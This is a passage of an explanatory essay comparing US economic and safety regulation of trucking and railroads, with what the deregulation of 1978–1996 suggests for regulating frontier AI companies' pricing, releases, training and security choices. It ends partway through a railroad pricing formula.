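# What economic deregulation implies for regulating the operational choices of frontier AI companies

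## Economic regulation, safety regulation and the decisions of an AI company

Economic regulation is government control of prices, entry, exit and terms of service in an industry. Federal economic regulation in the United States began in 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to keep railroad rates reasonable. By 1938 Congress had extended it to trucks, buses, airlines, telephones, electricity and natural gas. A trucking company in the 1960s needed federal permission to carry a particular kind of goods to a particular city, and had to file its prices thirty days before charging them. In the early 1970s, according to the economist Paul Joskow's *Regulation and Deregulation After 25 Years*, some form of price or entry control covered airlines, trucking, railroads, electric power, natural gas, petroleum, cable television, car insurance, hospital services and other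 industries.

Between 1978 and 1996 Congress loosened or removed most of the federal controls, and economists have since measured the effects on prices, costs and service. As Joskow notes, people use "deregulation" loosely for the whole package of restructuring an industry, freeing prices and entry where firms can compete, and writing new rules for the parts that remain monopolies, such as power lines and local telephone networks.

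Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. No US agency sets their prices or limits their number. Proposals to control some of what they do often draw on the rules for the older industries, sometimes those on rates and permits and sometimes those on accidents.

### Two kinds of rule

Safety regulation covers risks to health, life, property or the environment, regardless of prices or the number of firms. In trucking, economic regulation covers the price of a journey, while safety regulation covers the condition of the brakes and how long the driver may drive.

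One agency can regulate both economics and safety. According to a history of the ICC in The Federal Lawyer (2015), the Motor Carrier Act of 1935 gave the commission authority over entry and rates in trucking, and also over drivers' qualifications, their maximum hours and equipment standards. In 1966 the truck safety bureau moved from the ICC to the new Department of Transportation, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking (1999). Congress relaxed entry and rate control in 1980 and removed most of what remained in 1994, but it kept the rules on safety and insurance. The ICC closed on 1 January 1996. Truck safety got a separate federal agency four years later, when the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration was founded on 1 January 2000, according to the agency's *History*.

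The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of domestic fares and routes and led to the board's closure, but the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate the safety of aircraft and carriers. Rose (2014), in *Learning from the Past*, found that governments dismantled price and entry controls in many industries but rarely deregulated risk, product quality, health or environmental impact.

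Staff numbers fit that account, with some qualifications. *Regulators' Budget* (Febrizio and Warren 2020) counts the employees of US federal regulatory agencies. Agencies that apply economic regulation to a specific industry had 19,791 staff in 1970 and 6,723 in 2000. Over the same years, the staff of agencies for "social regulation", a wider category that covers safety, health, security and the environment, grew from 57,685 to 143,232. Much of that growth came from border and homeland security, but staff outside those areas still more than doubled, from about 35,200 to about 82,800. Economic regulation as a whole had about 32,600 staff in both years, because agencies that oversee finance and general business grew while the transport and energy regulators shrank.

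Many people confuse economic regulation with safety regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has complained that much of the public believes the deregulation of the late twentieth century repealed environmental and consumer protections.

The line between economic and safety regulation is not always sharp. A law-and-economics encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, a legal reference site, classifies minimum quality standards and compulsory professional qualifications as economic regulation because they shape who may sell and what they may sell. Medicines are also hard to classify. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective, so the government controls entry product by product, but it does not directly oversee prices outside the public insurance programmes. A workable test is what the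 applicant has to prove. A permit is economic regulation if a trucker must show that a route needs another carrier to get it. Drug approval is safety regulation because the company must show that the drug is safe, even when the requirement leaves fewer sellers in the market.

### Grounds for intervention, and what can go wrong

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more. A town's water supply is an example, because a second company would have to dig up the same streets to lay its own pipes, and households would end up paying for both sets. Competition cannot hold prices down in such a market, so governments have tried other means. Cost-of-service regulation sets prices so that a company recovers its approved costs plus an allowed return on capital. A price cap fixes a maximum price for some years, so the company keeps what it saves by cutting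 costs. An access obligation requires a company to let competitors or customers use a facility on regulated terms, as when a gas producer ships its gas through another company's pipeline. It is often hard to tell in advance how far a natural monopoly extends. Winston (1998), in *U.S. Industry Adjustment to Economic Deregulation*, argued that experience is a better guide than theory, because competition developed after deregulation even in markets where people had thought the barriers to it were natural.

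An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Suppose a shipper and a trucker agree on a cheap overnight run with a tired driver. Both gain, but a family in an oncoming car bears some of the risk without having agreed to it. Lower freight rates and more trucking companies do not protect that family, so the usual remedies address the harm directly, such as a limit on driving hours, liability for accidents, or a charge on whatever does the damage.

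Information asymmetry means that a company knows facts about its costs or risks that the regulator does not. A car mechanic, similarly, can see whether the gearbox needs replacing, while the customer has to take the mechanic's word. This is a reason to regulate, because buyers cannot judge what they are buying, but it also makes regulation harder, because the regulator is in the same position as the customer. An agency that sets electricity prices, for example, depends on the utility for cost figures. Joskow suspected that American regulators found the idea of information asymmetry insulting, and noticed that they accepted schemes built around it more readily when economists called them "performance based".

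Rules can also create the kind of profit they exist to prevent. When a rule limits competition, the income above the competitive level that results is called regulatory rent. If a city fixes the number of taxi licences and demand for rides grows, the licences become valuable, and their owners collect that value without providing a better service. People other than shareholders also receive such income. Rose points out that much of the loudest criticism of deregulation came from groups that lost by it, including executives, labour unions defending their wages, and customers whom the old price structure had favoured.

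Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry or another organised group. The Federal Lawyer retells the best-known American illustration. Competitors could protest any rate that a trucker filed with the ICC, and railroads routinely did. A Nebraska firm, Hilt Truck Line, grew tired of this and filed an invented rate for carrying Tibetan yak fat to Chicago, in 80,000-pound loads, at 45 cents per hundred pounds. Several railroads protested, claiming that they already hauled yak fat by the million tons and that truckers could not do it at that price. The ICC ruled for the railroads. The story reached the newspapers and became a common argument for deregulating trucking. It is only an anecdote, but it shows how a procedure open to every incumbent can become a barrier to newcomers.

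### The statutes

Congress created most of the federal controls between 1887 and 1938. The table lists each industry's founding statute, the main reforms of 1978 to 1996, and what regulators still controlled afterwards.

| Industry | Federal control begins | Main reforms, 1978–1996 | What regulators still controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1887, Interstate Commerce Act | 1980, Staggers Rail Act; 1995, ICC Termination Act | Maximum rates where a railroad faces no effective competition; mergers; safety (since 1893) |
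| Trucking | 1935, Motor Carrier Act | 1980, Motor Carrier Act; 1994, Trucking Industry Regulatory Reform Act; 1995, ICC Termination Act | Registration, insurance, safety and driving hours; tariffs of household movers |
| Telephones | 1910, Mann-Elkins Act (under the ICC); 1934, Communications Act (under the new Federal Communications Commission) | 1996, Telecommunications Act | Rivals' access to local networks; radio spectrum licences; many local rates |
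| Electricity | 1935, Federal Power Act | 1978, Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act; 1992, Energy Policy Act; 1996, federal order opening transmission lines | Transmission and distribution; in many states, the whole utility under cost-of-service regulation |
| Natural gas | 1938, Natural Gas Act | 1978, Natural Gas Policy Act; 1989, Natural Gas Wellhead Decontrol Act | Pipeline rates and access to pipelines |
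| Airlines | 1938, Civil Aeronautics Act | 1978, Airline Deregulation Act | Safety; mergers; subsidised service to small towns |

The right-hand column varies a good deal. In 1998, Winston counted airlines and trucking as the only major American industries that were fully deregulated in price, entry and exit. Rail kept a small economic regulator, the Surface Transportation Board. It has employed between 100 and 200 people since its founding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Surface Transportation Board (STB)* (2025), compared with more than 2,000 at the ICC's peak. Congress also reversed itself on cable television prices, freeing them in 1984, controlling them again in 1992 and freeing them once more in 1996.

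### Measuring what deregulation did

Whether any of this helped consumers is harder to establish than it looks. A counterfactual estimate is an estimate of what would have happened without the policy change, used to isolate its effect. Write P₀ for the price before the reform, P₁ for the price some years later, and P₁* for the price that the old rules would have produced in that later year. The effect of the reform is P₁ − P₁*. A before-and-after comparison gives something else:

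P₁ − P₀ = (P₁ − P₁*) + (P₁* − P₀)

The last term is the change that would have happened without deregulation. Suppose the rate for a shipment falls from $100 to $90 after deregulation. If cheaper diesel would have lowered the regulated rate to $85, deregulation made the shipment $5 more expensive. If higher fuel costs would have raised the regulated rate to $120, deregulation made it $30 cheaper, even though the observed drop is $10 in both cases.

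P₁* is never observed, and Winston says it is difficult to estimate because of the business cycle, technical change that deregulation may or may not have contributed to, and changes in service quality. In air travel, for example, while the government fixed fares, airlines on the same route competed by adding flights, which left many seats empty. Joskow puts the average share of seats filled at about 52 percent under regulation and 72 percent in 2003. A cheaper seat on a fuller plane is not quite the same product. Some economists would add that regulators might have improved with practice, so the estimate should assume better regulation than the old system provided. Winston saw little evidence that regulators learn in this way.

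Because of these difficulties, many studies only track inflation-adjusted costs or prices over time. Winston relied on such figures too, calling them strongly suggestive and broadly consistent with the few rigorous counterfactuals. They deserve less weight than estimates that model what would have happened without deregulation.

Another approach is to find a comparable market that the rule did not cover. The Civil Aeronautics Board had no power over flights within a single state, and Texas and California chose not to control fares on theirs. Fares there were clearly lower than on similar regulated routes. Joskow thinks this comparison moved policymakers more than the economists' models did, and that airline deregulation would have been hard to sell without it. But such comparisons can mislead. In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in American states with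 and without a regulatory commission, and reported that commissions lowered prices by less than two percent, which seemed to show that regulation was futile. Economists later found that a variable that should have been coded as 1 had been entered as 10, and the corrected effect was a reduction of roughly 25 percent. Joskow points out a more basic flaw, which is that cities regulated electricity through franchises in many of the supposedly unregulated states, so the paper had largely compared one form of regulation with another.

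### What a frontier AI company decides

The operational choices of a frontier AI company are its decisions on prices, customers, release dates, training, internal use of models, computing power, security and safety staff. Training fits a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to very large amounts of data on specialised chips. The company may release a model by selling access while keeping the parameters to itself, or by publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters others can download and run. The table marks the decisions to which each kind of rule could apply, whether or not the rule would do any good.

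| Choice | Price and entry rules | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of subscriptions and paid use | Yes: price caps, cost-of-service rates, bans on favouring some buyers | No |
| Customers: whom to serve, refuse or cut off | Yes: a duty to serve, or an access obligation towards competitors | Yes: identity checks, bans on supplying dangerous users |
| Releases: when, in what form, and when to withdraw a model | Yes: permits for new services, limits on exit | Yes: tests or approval before release |
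| Training: which models, how large, on what data | Indirectly, through entry permits or approval of investment | Yes: tests during training, limits on dangerous abilities |
| Internal use of models before or without sale | Hardly: there is no sale and so no price | Yes: limits on risky uses, monitoring, reporting |
| Computing power: how much to buy, build or share | Yes: approval of investment, access obligations on data centres | Partly: reporting, limits on very large training runs |
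| Security against theft or sabotage of models | Only as a cost that a rate regulator accepts or rejects | Yes: minimum standards |
| Safety staff and their authority | Only as a cost that a rate regulator accepts or rejects | Yes: required tests, staffing or independent review |

The table includes withdrawal because regulators in the older industries could control exit. The ICC made some railroads keep running services that lost money. A comparable rule would require an AI company to keep an old model available to customers who had built products on it.

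Both kinds of rule can apply to customers and releases, where the same legal form can serve different purposes. A release permit that required a company to show that existing models did not already meet the need would be an economic rule like the ICC's, while one that depended on test results for misuse would be a safety rule. Either permit could delay a rival's product, which an incumbent might welcome.

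Governments once controlled prices and entry in trucking, railroads, telecommunications and energy, then largely stopped. The results of both policies bear on which operational choices of frontier AI companies governments should control, and with what kind of rule. Much depends on how closely a frontier AI company resembles the firms in those industries: whether one company could serve the market more cheaply than several, how much of the harm from its models falls on people who never dealt with it, and how much it knows about its systems that an outside regulator could not find out.

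## Trucking: entry permits and collectively set rates

Trucking lacks the features that usually justify price control. A large carrier has little cost advantage over a small one, and trucks can move from a poor route to a better one. *Disentangling Regulatory Policy* (Daniel and Kleit 1994), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), places trucking close to the textbook model of competition among many small firms. The federal government nevertheless regulated trucking like a railroad from 1935 to 1980.

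The demand for trucking regulation grew out of the Depression, when many unemployed people started trucking businesses because it was cheap to do so, and rates fell. Railroads and large trucking firms, whose markets were under threat, pressed for regulation, as did the ICC. The truckers' trade body, the American Trucking Associations, opposed federal regulation until the Supreme Court struck down the law under which truckers had been writing their own rules against competition. The trade body then supported regulation, and Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act.

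### How the controls worked

A new carrier needed a federal certificate of public convenience and necessity for its goods and routes, and to get one it had to show that the public needed the service. The economist Thomas Gale Moore, a critic of the system, wrote in *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation* (1991) that the ICC considered an application only if no other carrier had authority to provide the service. If an existing carrier then offered to provide it, the ICC rejected the application. Promising lower prices did not help, because taking business from existing carriers was a reason for refusal.

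A "grandfather" clause entitled companies already running trucks in 1935 to certificates without proof of need, if they could document their earlier service. But the ICC demanded meticulous records and granted fewer than a third of some 89,000 applications, with considerable restrictions.

Certificates also restricted how carriers used their trucks. A company with authority to haul tiles from one city to another often had no authority to carry anything back, so the truck went home empty. A carrier that bought a second certificate might still have to take an indirect route. Moore's entry on trucking at the economics reference site Econlib gives the example of a carrier with rights from Cleveland to Buffalo that bought rights from Buffalo to Pittsburgh. It had to send freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, although the direct road is much shorter.

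Carriers set most rates collectively through regional associations called rate bureaus. In 1948 Congress exempted the bureaus from the antitrust laws, over President Truman's veto. Before 1980 virtually all interstate common carriers (those serving the general public) set their rates this way, and few departed from the published figure, according to the FTC. A carrier that wanted to charge less faced protests, as Hilt Truck Line did over its yak fat rate. The ICC normally suspended a protested rate while it investigated, and rejected any that fell below its estimate of full cost.

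When the bureaus asked for increases, the ICC relied mainly on the operating ratio, which is operating costs divided by revenue (Kafoglis, *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking*, 1977). Higher costs were thus a reason for higher rates. A carrier had little to gain from resisting the drivers' union, the Teamsters, because its competitors would be paying the same wages and charging the same rates.

Farm goods provide a test of how much entry permits and collectively set rates added to prices. Congress had exempted farm goods from the 1935 Act, and in the 1950s the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption covered dressed poultry and frozen fruit and vegetables. Department of Agriculture studies that Moore cites found that rates then fell by a third on average for fresh poultry, by 36 percent for frozen poultry and by 19 percent for frozen fruit and vegetables. This is better evidence than most before-and-after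 comparisons because the goods and roads stayed the same and the change in regulation came from a court rather than the market.

### What a certificate was worth

The ICC denied that it kept newcomers out, noting that it approved more than 80 percent of applications. It also denied that certificates raised rates, because carriers could not count them among the assets on which they earned a return. Kafoglis noticed that truckers nevertheless paid large sums for certificates. In 1974 the American Trucking Associations put the going price at 15 to 20 percent of the yearly revenue that a certificate brought in. Associated Transport valued its certificates at $976,000 on its books and sold them at auction in 1976 for $20.6 million.

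Kafoglis's explanation was that most approvals covered narrow services that nobody contested, such as deliveries to one new factory. A company that wanted to compete with established carriers had to buy one of them out, or buy its certificate. The price then reflected the profit that scarcity made possible. If a carrier has invested K, earns a return r, and its investors would accept a return c, the certificate is worth

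V = (r − c) × K / c

In Kafoglis's example, a trucker invests $80,000 and earns 12 percent where 10 percent would have been enough. The extra $1,600 a year, divided by 0.10, makes the certificate worth $16,000. Its value grows as the business grows.

He also had ICC data on 43 certificates sold between 1967 and 1971. The sellers had paid $776,800 for them in total and received $3,844,100 after holding them for about ten years on average, a gain of 13 percent a year after inflation. The sample is small and includes only certificates that sold. Buyers were also paying partly for a real improvement, since they could use a certificate to join routes that the ICC had kept apart.

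Most certificates in the 1970s traced back to the grandfather clause, so much of the gain went to firms that had been in business in 1935, or to their successors. Later buyers had paid a price that reflected the protected profits, so they could expect only an ordinary return and had the most to lose if the ICC began to issue certificates freely. By 1990 it had done so, the number of licensed carriers had risen from about 17,000 to more than 40,000, and certificates were nearly worthless.

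### Who held the rents

Certificate prices show that regulatory rents existed, but not how owners and workers divided them. Nancy Rose studied both groups, starting with owners. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, so if news of coming deregulation makes trucking shares fall, the size of the fall indicates how much of the expected profit depended on regulation. Using this method, *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose 1985) found losses of 8 to 19 percent of total firm value. The method covers only companies with traded shares and misses any loss that investors foresaw before the announcements.

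Her second study, *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (Rose, 1987), found that unionised drivers earned 50 percent more than non-union drivers before deregulation. Afterwards the premium fell to less than 30 percent, which implied that union members lost $950 million to $1.6 billion a year. Non-union drivers seem to have had no significant share in the rents. According to Williams's MIT lecture notes, *Firm-level determinants of wages and productivity* (2015), the evidence combined the Teamsters' contracts, in which general wage increases stopped in 1982, with wage data from a national household survey. Rose roughly estimated that rents came to between 5 and 9 percent of the industry's revenue and that the union captured 65 to 76 percent of them.

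Owners therefore kept about a quarter to a third, and the drivers' union got most of the rest. This helps explain why the Teamsters and the American Trucking Associations fought reform together. Shippers also paid for the empty return trips and detours, which enriched nobody.

### Separating entry rules from rate rules

States combined entry control, rate control and collective rate-setting in different ways, so comparing state rules can show which of them did the damage. The removal of the federal system cannot show this because that system combined all three. Daniel and Kleit used trucking rates on file in the spring of 1987, when the federal government had already loosened its controls but most states still regulated trucking within their borders.

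Their data matched each route inside a state with an interstate route that started in the same city, covered about the same distance and ended in a city of similar size. Since the same federal rules applied to all interstate routes, differences in interstate rates between states had to come from local conditions such as wages, fuel and terrain. Daniel and Kleit used those differences to control for cost. They took each state's rules from an annual survey of people familiar with state trucking law. Their equation for the rate R on a route of M miles was, in simplified form,

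log R = a + b·log M

where a and b could both vary with the state's costs and with its rules, so that the effect of a rule could depend on distance. For strict rate control, the estimated effect on a small shipment travelling 200 miles is −0.301 + 0.068 × log 200 = 0.059, which works out at a rate about 6 percent higher.

The table gives the estimated increase in rates at the median distance, holding the other rules constant. The first two columns are for part loads, which share a truck with other customers' goods. The last is for full loads, in which one customer's goods fill the truck.

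| State rule | Under 500 lb (38 states) | 2,000 lb (36 states) | 20,000 lb, full load (17 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rate control | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| Strict entry control, incumbents' protests very effective | 25% | 21% | 8% (not significant) |
| Strict entry control, protests somewhat effective | 32% | 22% | −2% (not significant) |
| Antitrust immunity for rate bureaus | 18% | 12% | −1% (not significant) |

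Entry control had the largest effect on part-load rates, especially in combination with other rules. In states that also gave rate bureaus immunity, strict entry control raised these rates by roughly 30 to 55 percent, probably because a high agreed price attracts newcomers who undercut it unless a permit system keeps them out. Daniel and Kleit concluded that states with several kinds of control should loosen entry first. The same reasoning would apply to a licence for AI models if it limited the number of sellers.

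The full-load results are less reliable because the data contain only class rates, the standard prices for broad categories of goods. In 1980 about 90 percent of part-load shipments by common carriers moved at class rates, but only 27 percent of full loads did. Two other problems affect the study more widely. Filed rates were often higher than the rates customers paid, so Daniel and Kleit subtracted typical discounts. Without that adjustment, the estimated effects of entry and rate rules shrank, and some turned negative. Almost every state with strict rate control also had strict entry control (17 of the 19 in the smallest weight class), so the study shows what rate control adds where entry is already restricted but provides little evidence about rate control alone.

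### Loosening the rules, 1975 to 1995

The ICC began to relax its rules before Congress acted. In 1975 it stopped rate bureaus from protesting against their members' independent rates, and at the end of 1976 it enlarged the exempt zones around major cities. The Economic Policy Institute's *Paying the Toll* says the real change began in 1977, while Rose (1988), in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*, emphasises a burst of rulings in 1978 and early 1979. Applications for new authority rose from 6,746 in fiscal 1976 to 22,235 in fiscal 1980.

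Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1980 partly to codify and partly to limit what the commission was already doing. The Act kept the certificate, but applicants no longer had to prove that the public needed their service. Instead, anyone who objected had to show that the service was inconsistent with public convenience and necessity, and loss of revenue to existing carriers was not enough by itself. Only carriers with authority to provide the same service could protest. In fiscal 1987, 56 of more than 9,500 applications drew protests. The Act also let carriers raise or lower rates by 15 percent without challenge, and it barred rate bureaus from agreeing on rates for routes that a single carrier could serve.

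Carriers still had to file their rates, but many negotiated discounts without filing them. When such a carrier went bankrupt, its trustees could sue former customers for the difference between the filed rate and the agreed one. The ICC sided with the customers, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the law required customers to pay the filed rate.

State controls lasted longer, and 42 states still regulated trucking within their borders in 1991. Companies shipped goods farther to avoid these controls. Procter & Gamble found it cheaper to supply Tyler, Texas, from Tennessee, 600 miles away, than from its own plant in Dallas, 80 miles away. The Cato Institute described truckers who routinely drove goods over a state line and back so that the trip would count as interstate. Acts of Congress in 1994 and 1995 ended the state controls and most of the remaining federal ones.

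### How far rates fell

By the mid-1990s, inflation-adjusted rates per vehicle mile had fallen by at least 35 percent for part loads and at least 75 percent for full loads, according to figures Winston compiled. These are raw changes over time, so they don't isolate the effect of the 1980 Act. Ying and Keeler (1991) tried to do that in *Pricing in a Deregulated Environment* by estimating how the rates of larger general freight carriers depended on costs and demand, and then simulating rates without the reform. By their estimate, deregulation had lowered rates by 15 to 20 percent by 1983 and by 25 to 35 percent by 1985.

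For part loads, which are the main business of general freight carriers, the two sets of figures are close. The 75 percent for full loads is much harder to attribute to deregulation. Rose's 1988 figures show revenue per ton-mile falling by 24 percent between 1978 and 1984 for contract carriers, which mostly haul full loads, and Moore's survey of shippers found that full-load rates fell by about 25 percent between 1977 and 1982. Winston's figure covers another decade, in which computers and satellite tracking cut costs. Winston argues that regulated firms would have had little reason to use the new technology well, but some of the saving would surely have come without deregulation.

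The mix of traffic also changed. Winston notes that full-load carriers largely gave up their part-load side business, which costs more per mile. For example, a carrier that earns $4 a mile on part loads and $1 on full loads, and drives the same distance with each, averages $2.50 a mile. If it drops the part loads, its average falls 60 percent to $1, although no customer is paying less.

Raw figures can also understate deregulation's effect on rates. Common carriers' real revenue per ton-mile fell by about 2.4 percent a year both from 1970 to 1978 and from 1978 to 1984, but oil prices rose steeply in 1979 and 1980, which would have pushed regulated rates up.

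Other evidence supports a substantial fall in rates. Rose cites a study of ten firms which found that filed rates in Florida fell by about 15 percent after the state deregulated trucking within its borders in 1980, holding fuel prices and the type of shipment constant. She thought the true fall was larger because discounts from filed rates had become more common.

The 25 to 35 percent fall in rates is also several times larger than the rents Rose had estimated, which were 5 to 9 percent of revenue. If both figures are roughly right, shippers gained mostly from lower operating costs and less from cuts to excess profits and wages. The early cost data are mixed, however. In 1988 Rose found that general freight carriers' total operating expenses had stayed roughly constant in real terms and that average loads had become lighter. Winston's later figures are clearer evidence. They show that part-load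 operating costs per vehicle mile fell by 35 percent, the same as rates, while profits ended up slightly lower than they would have been under regulation.

### What drivers lost

Most of the new carriers after 1980 were non-union firms, and some unionised companies set up non-union subsidiaries. Non-union wages were 25 to 35 percent lower, and labour made up about 60 percent of operating costs, so unionised carriers could not compete for long on the old terms. The Teamsters accepted a wage freeze in 1982 and lower pay for new hires in 1985. After adjusting for differences between workers, real union wages fell by about 20 percent between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The severe recession of the early 1980s also contributed. The unionised share of trucking workers fell from around 60 percent in the late 1970s to 28 percent in 1985. Total trucking employment held up better, and was higher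 for most of the early 1980s than for most of the 1970s.

Hirsch (1988) tested whether deregulation was responsible, using household survey data from 1973 to 1985. The gap between union and non-union pay narrowed mainly among carriers that the ICC had regulated and in regions where non-union firms were most active. This pattern suggests that deregulation, more than the recession, was responsible. Non-union drivers' pay moved in line with the pay of similar non-union workers elsewhere in the economy, and union drivers still earned a sizeable premium after the reforms.

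Critics think the damage was much wider. *Every Which Way but Regulated*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, argues that open competition bankrupted 188 trucking companies, lowered wages across the industry and turned a route into the middle class into a hard, badly paid job. Average pay could have fallen across the industry even if non-union wages did not, because more drivers were now non-union. But the studies by Rose and Hirsch end in 1985, so they do not show what happened to drivers over the following decades.

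The critics have a stronger case on working conditions. Many long-haul drivers are not paid for work other than driving, such as waiting at a loading dock. *Safe Rates and Unpaid Labor* (2020) analyzed a federal survey of long-haul drivers and found that those who were paid for such work put in fewer hours, probably because they reached their target earnings sooner. Long hours lead to fatigue and accidents. The survey does not compare drivers before and after deregulation, so it cannot show that entry control would have prevented the problem. A rule requiring pay for waiting time would address it directly, without limiting the number of trucking companies.

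Drivers lost less from deregulation than customers gained. Daniel and Kleit cite an estimate by Winston and others that consumers gained more than $16 billion a year, in 1988 dollars, from the deregulation of trucking and railroads together, at least ten times Rose's estimate of the wage losses in trucking. Shippers and consumers shared those gains in small amounts, while the losses fell on a few hundred thousand union members, many of whom had spent years in the job.

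## Railroads: rate and exit control in an industry with high fixed costs

Railroads, unlike trucking, have high fixed costs. A railroad pays for its track, bridges and tunnels whether it runs one train a day or twenty, and it cannot move them when traffic falls. An extra ton of freight therefore costs much less to carry than the average ton, and a second line between the same two towns mostly duplicates the expense of the first. In 1887 many towns had one railroad and no practical alternative to it. These conditions made railroads the most promising part of the freight industry for price control, but by the 1970s several of the largest railroads were bankrupt, partly because of the controls.

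### Charging by the value of the goods

If a railroad charged each customer only the extra cost of moving that customer's freight, its revenue would not cover the cost of the track. Railroads therefore put most of the overhead on goods valuable enough to bear it, a practice called value-of-service pricing. They charged far more for a ton of clothing than for a ton of coal, even where the two cost about the same to haul.

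The railroads devised the practice themselves, and the ICC built it into the rates it approved. *An Elephants' Graveyard* (Langlois 2021) argues that these rates subsidised politically powerful bulk shippers at the expense of shippers of manufactured goods. Moore's *Clearing the Track* says the ICC often kept coal and grain rates below profitable levels and encouraged railroads to recover the losses by charging more for all other freight.

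Charging more to carry valuable goods covered a railroad's fixed costs only while the owners of those goods had no other way to ship them. Suppose a line costs $6 million a year to keep up, and each ton carried costs another $4. The line carries a million tons of coal at $6 a ton and half a million tons of manufactured goods at $12. Coal covers $2 million of the upkeep and manufactured goods cover $4 million, so the railroad breaks even. Then a trucker offers to haul the manufactured goods for $10 a ton. If the railroad matches the offer, manufactured goods cover only $3 million and the railroad is $1 million short. If it loses the traffic, it is $4 million short.

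Trucks took this traffic, and took more of it once the government began building the interstate highways in the 1950s. Railroads could not respond quickly because competitors could delay their rate cuts by protesting them, as they did with truckers' rate cuts. In 1961 the Southern Railroad introduced a 100-ton grain car, four times the standard size, that would lower costs by 60 percent. The ICC refused to approve it because it would hurt competitors, and the railroad had to litigate for four years before it could use the car. Rate increases also needed approval, so when wages and fuel prices rose in the 1970s, railroads paid the higher costs while they waited.

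### Lines that could not close

A company normally stops providing a service that loses money, but from 1920 a railroad needed the ICC's permission to abandon a line. Shippers and towns along the line could object, and they had good reason to, since they got the service while others covered the loss. Moore describes the same incentive for states to block mergers of competing lines, because a state's own shippers keep both lines while the railroads and their customers elsewhere pay for the duplication.

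Passenger trains also lost money as travellers moved to cars and aeroplanes. In 1965, according to Langlois, the already bankrupt New Haven railroad asked the ICC to let it end all 273 of its interstate passenger trains because the network was so run-down that operating them had become dangerous.

In the 1970s railroads earned less than 3 percent a year on their investment, well below the interest on a government bond. They could not raise money by issuing shares at such returns, so they put off maintenance, which slowed trains and led more customers to switch to trucks.

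The ICC responded by letting railroads merge. By 1968 it had approved 33 of 38 merger applications, including the one from the Pennsylvania and the New York Central, the two main railroads of the Northeast. The Justice Department withdrew its objections on condition that the new company also take over the New Haven. The Penn Central began operating in February 1968 with little planning, and separate staffs ran it from two cities. Its shares fell from more than $71 in 1969 to $12.75 in June 1970, when it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

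Regulation was only one of the causes. The Penn Central was badly managed, the northeast was losing heavy industry, and the government was paying for highways and airports. Union rules required firemen on locomotives that had no boilers to stoke. Railroads elsewhere were regulated by the same ICC and mostly survived. But regulation kept the northeastern railroads from changing their rates or dropping unprofitable lines, the usual ways to cope with a shrinking market.

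Congress moved most intercity passenger trains to a new corporation, Amtrak, in the early 1970s. It then combined the Penn Central and other bankrupt freight railroads into Conrail, a federally owned company. Conrail initially lost more than $30 million a quarter, so taxpayers were now paying for the results of the ICC's rules.

### The Staggers Rail Act of 1980

The Staggers Act let railroads set their own rates unless they had "market dominance", meaning that the shipper had no effective competition. The regulator may not find market dominance if the rate is below 180 percent of the shipment's variable cost, the part that changes with traffic. If fuel, crew time and similar expenses come to $10 a ton, a customer cannot challenge a rate of $17. A customer who pays $25 can, but has to show that no other railroad, truck or barge is a realistic alternative. Langlois estimates that about 60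 percent of traffic moved at market rates and the other 40 percent on routes considered subject to market dominance.

Congress also legalised private contracts between railroads and shippers, which the old system had effectively prevented. Some shippers agreed to unload cars faster or send freight in larger batches in return for lower rates. By 1998, more than half of rail traffic moved at contract rates, according to Winston.

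Railroads still needed permission to abandon a line, but the ICC now had to meet deadlines for its decisions and approve any application that nobody protested. Railroads also sold many branch lines to small operators, often non-union, that could run them more cheaply. The ICC kept control over mergers and could still order one railroad to open its track or terminals to another.

### Rates, costs and service after 1980

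Average rail rates fell by 46 percent in real terms between 1982 and 1996, according to the economist Jerry Ellig's *Railroad Deregulation and Consumer Welfare* (2002). Rates for individual commodities also fell, by between 29 and 56 percent, so a change in the mix of traffic does not explain the drop. As in trucking, such a change could lower the average without any customer paying less.

Ellig attributed at least a third of the reduction to deregulation, and possibly much more. With the 1982 rate set at 100, the 1996 rate was 54. A third of that 46-point drop is about 15 points, so without deregulation the rate would have been 69 or higher. By that estimate, customers in 1996 were paying at least a fifth less than they would have under the old rules. The rest of the drop may have come from technology and other trends that would have continued anyway.

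Wesley Wilson's *Cost Savings and Productivity in the Railroad Industry* (1997) estimated how railroads' costs depended on their traffic, their networks and the prices of labour and fuel, and how that relationship changed under deregulation. Costs per revenue ton-mile (a ton of paying freight carried one mile) were 41 to 44 percent lower by 1989, and productivity grew by 6 to 7 percent a year from 1981 to 1988. This is better evidence than a raw trend because cheaper fuel or heavier traffic cannot explain the result. Separating the effect of deregulation from other changes around 1980 is harder. Langlois, for example, thinks federal spending on the railroads in the 1970s laid the foundations for the recovery.

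Railroads abandoned about a third of their track, and their profits rose even though rates were falling. Conrail made money in 1981, during a recession. Winston and three colleagues found in a 1990 book that by 1985 delivery times had also fallen by almost 30 percent and become more predictable. Predictable deliveries allow factories to keep less stock. The book valued the faster, more predictable service at $2 billion to $6 billion a year to shippers, in 1977 dollars.

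Workers did less well. Railroad employment fell from 1.2 million in 1950 to 182,000 at the end of the century. Much of that decline came before 1980, so deregulation does not explain all of it, but ton-miles per employee rose from 2 million in 1980 to 7.5 million in 1998.

### Why economists had expected rates to rise

Railroads in the 1970s earned too little to replace their equipment, and the ICC was holding some of their rates down. Anyone who assumed that the railroads' costs would stay the same would have expected rates to rise once the controls were lifted. Winston says that predictions about deregulation generally came from static models, which assumed that technology and operations would change little.

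The size of the mistake is easy to see in an example. The most profitable price for a monopolist is

P = C × e / (e − 1)

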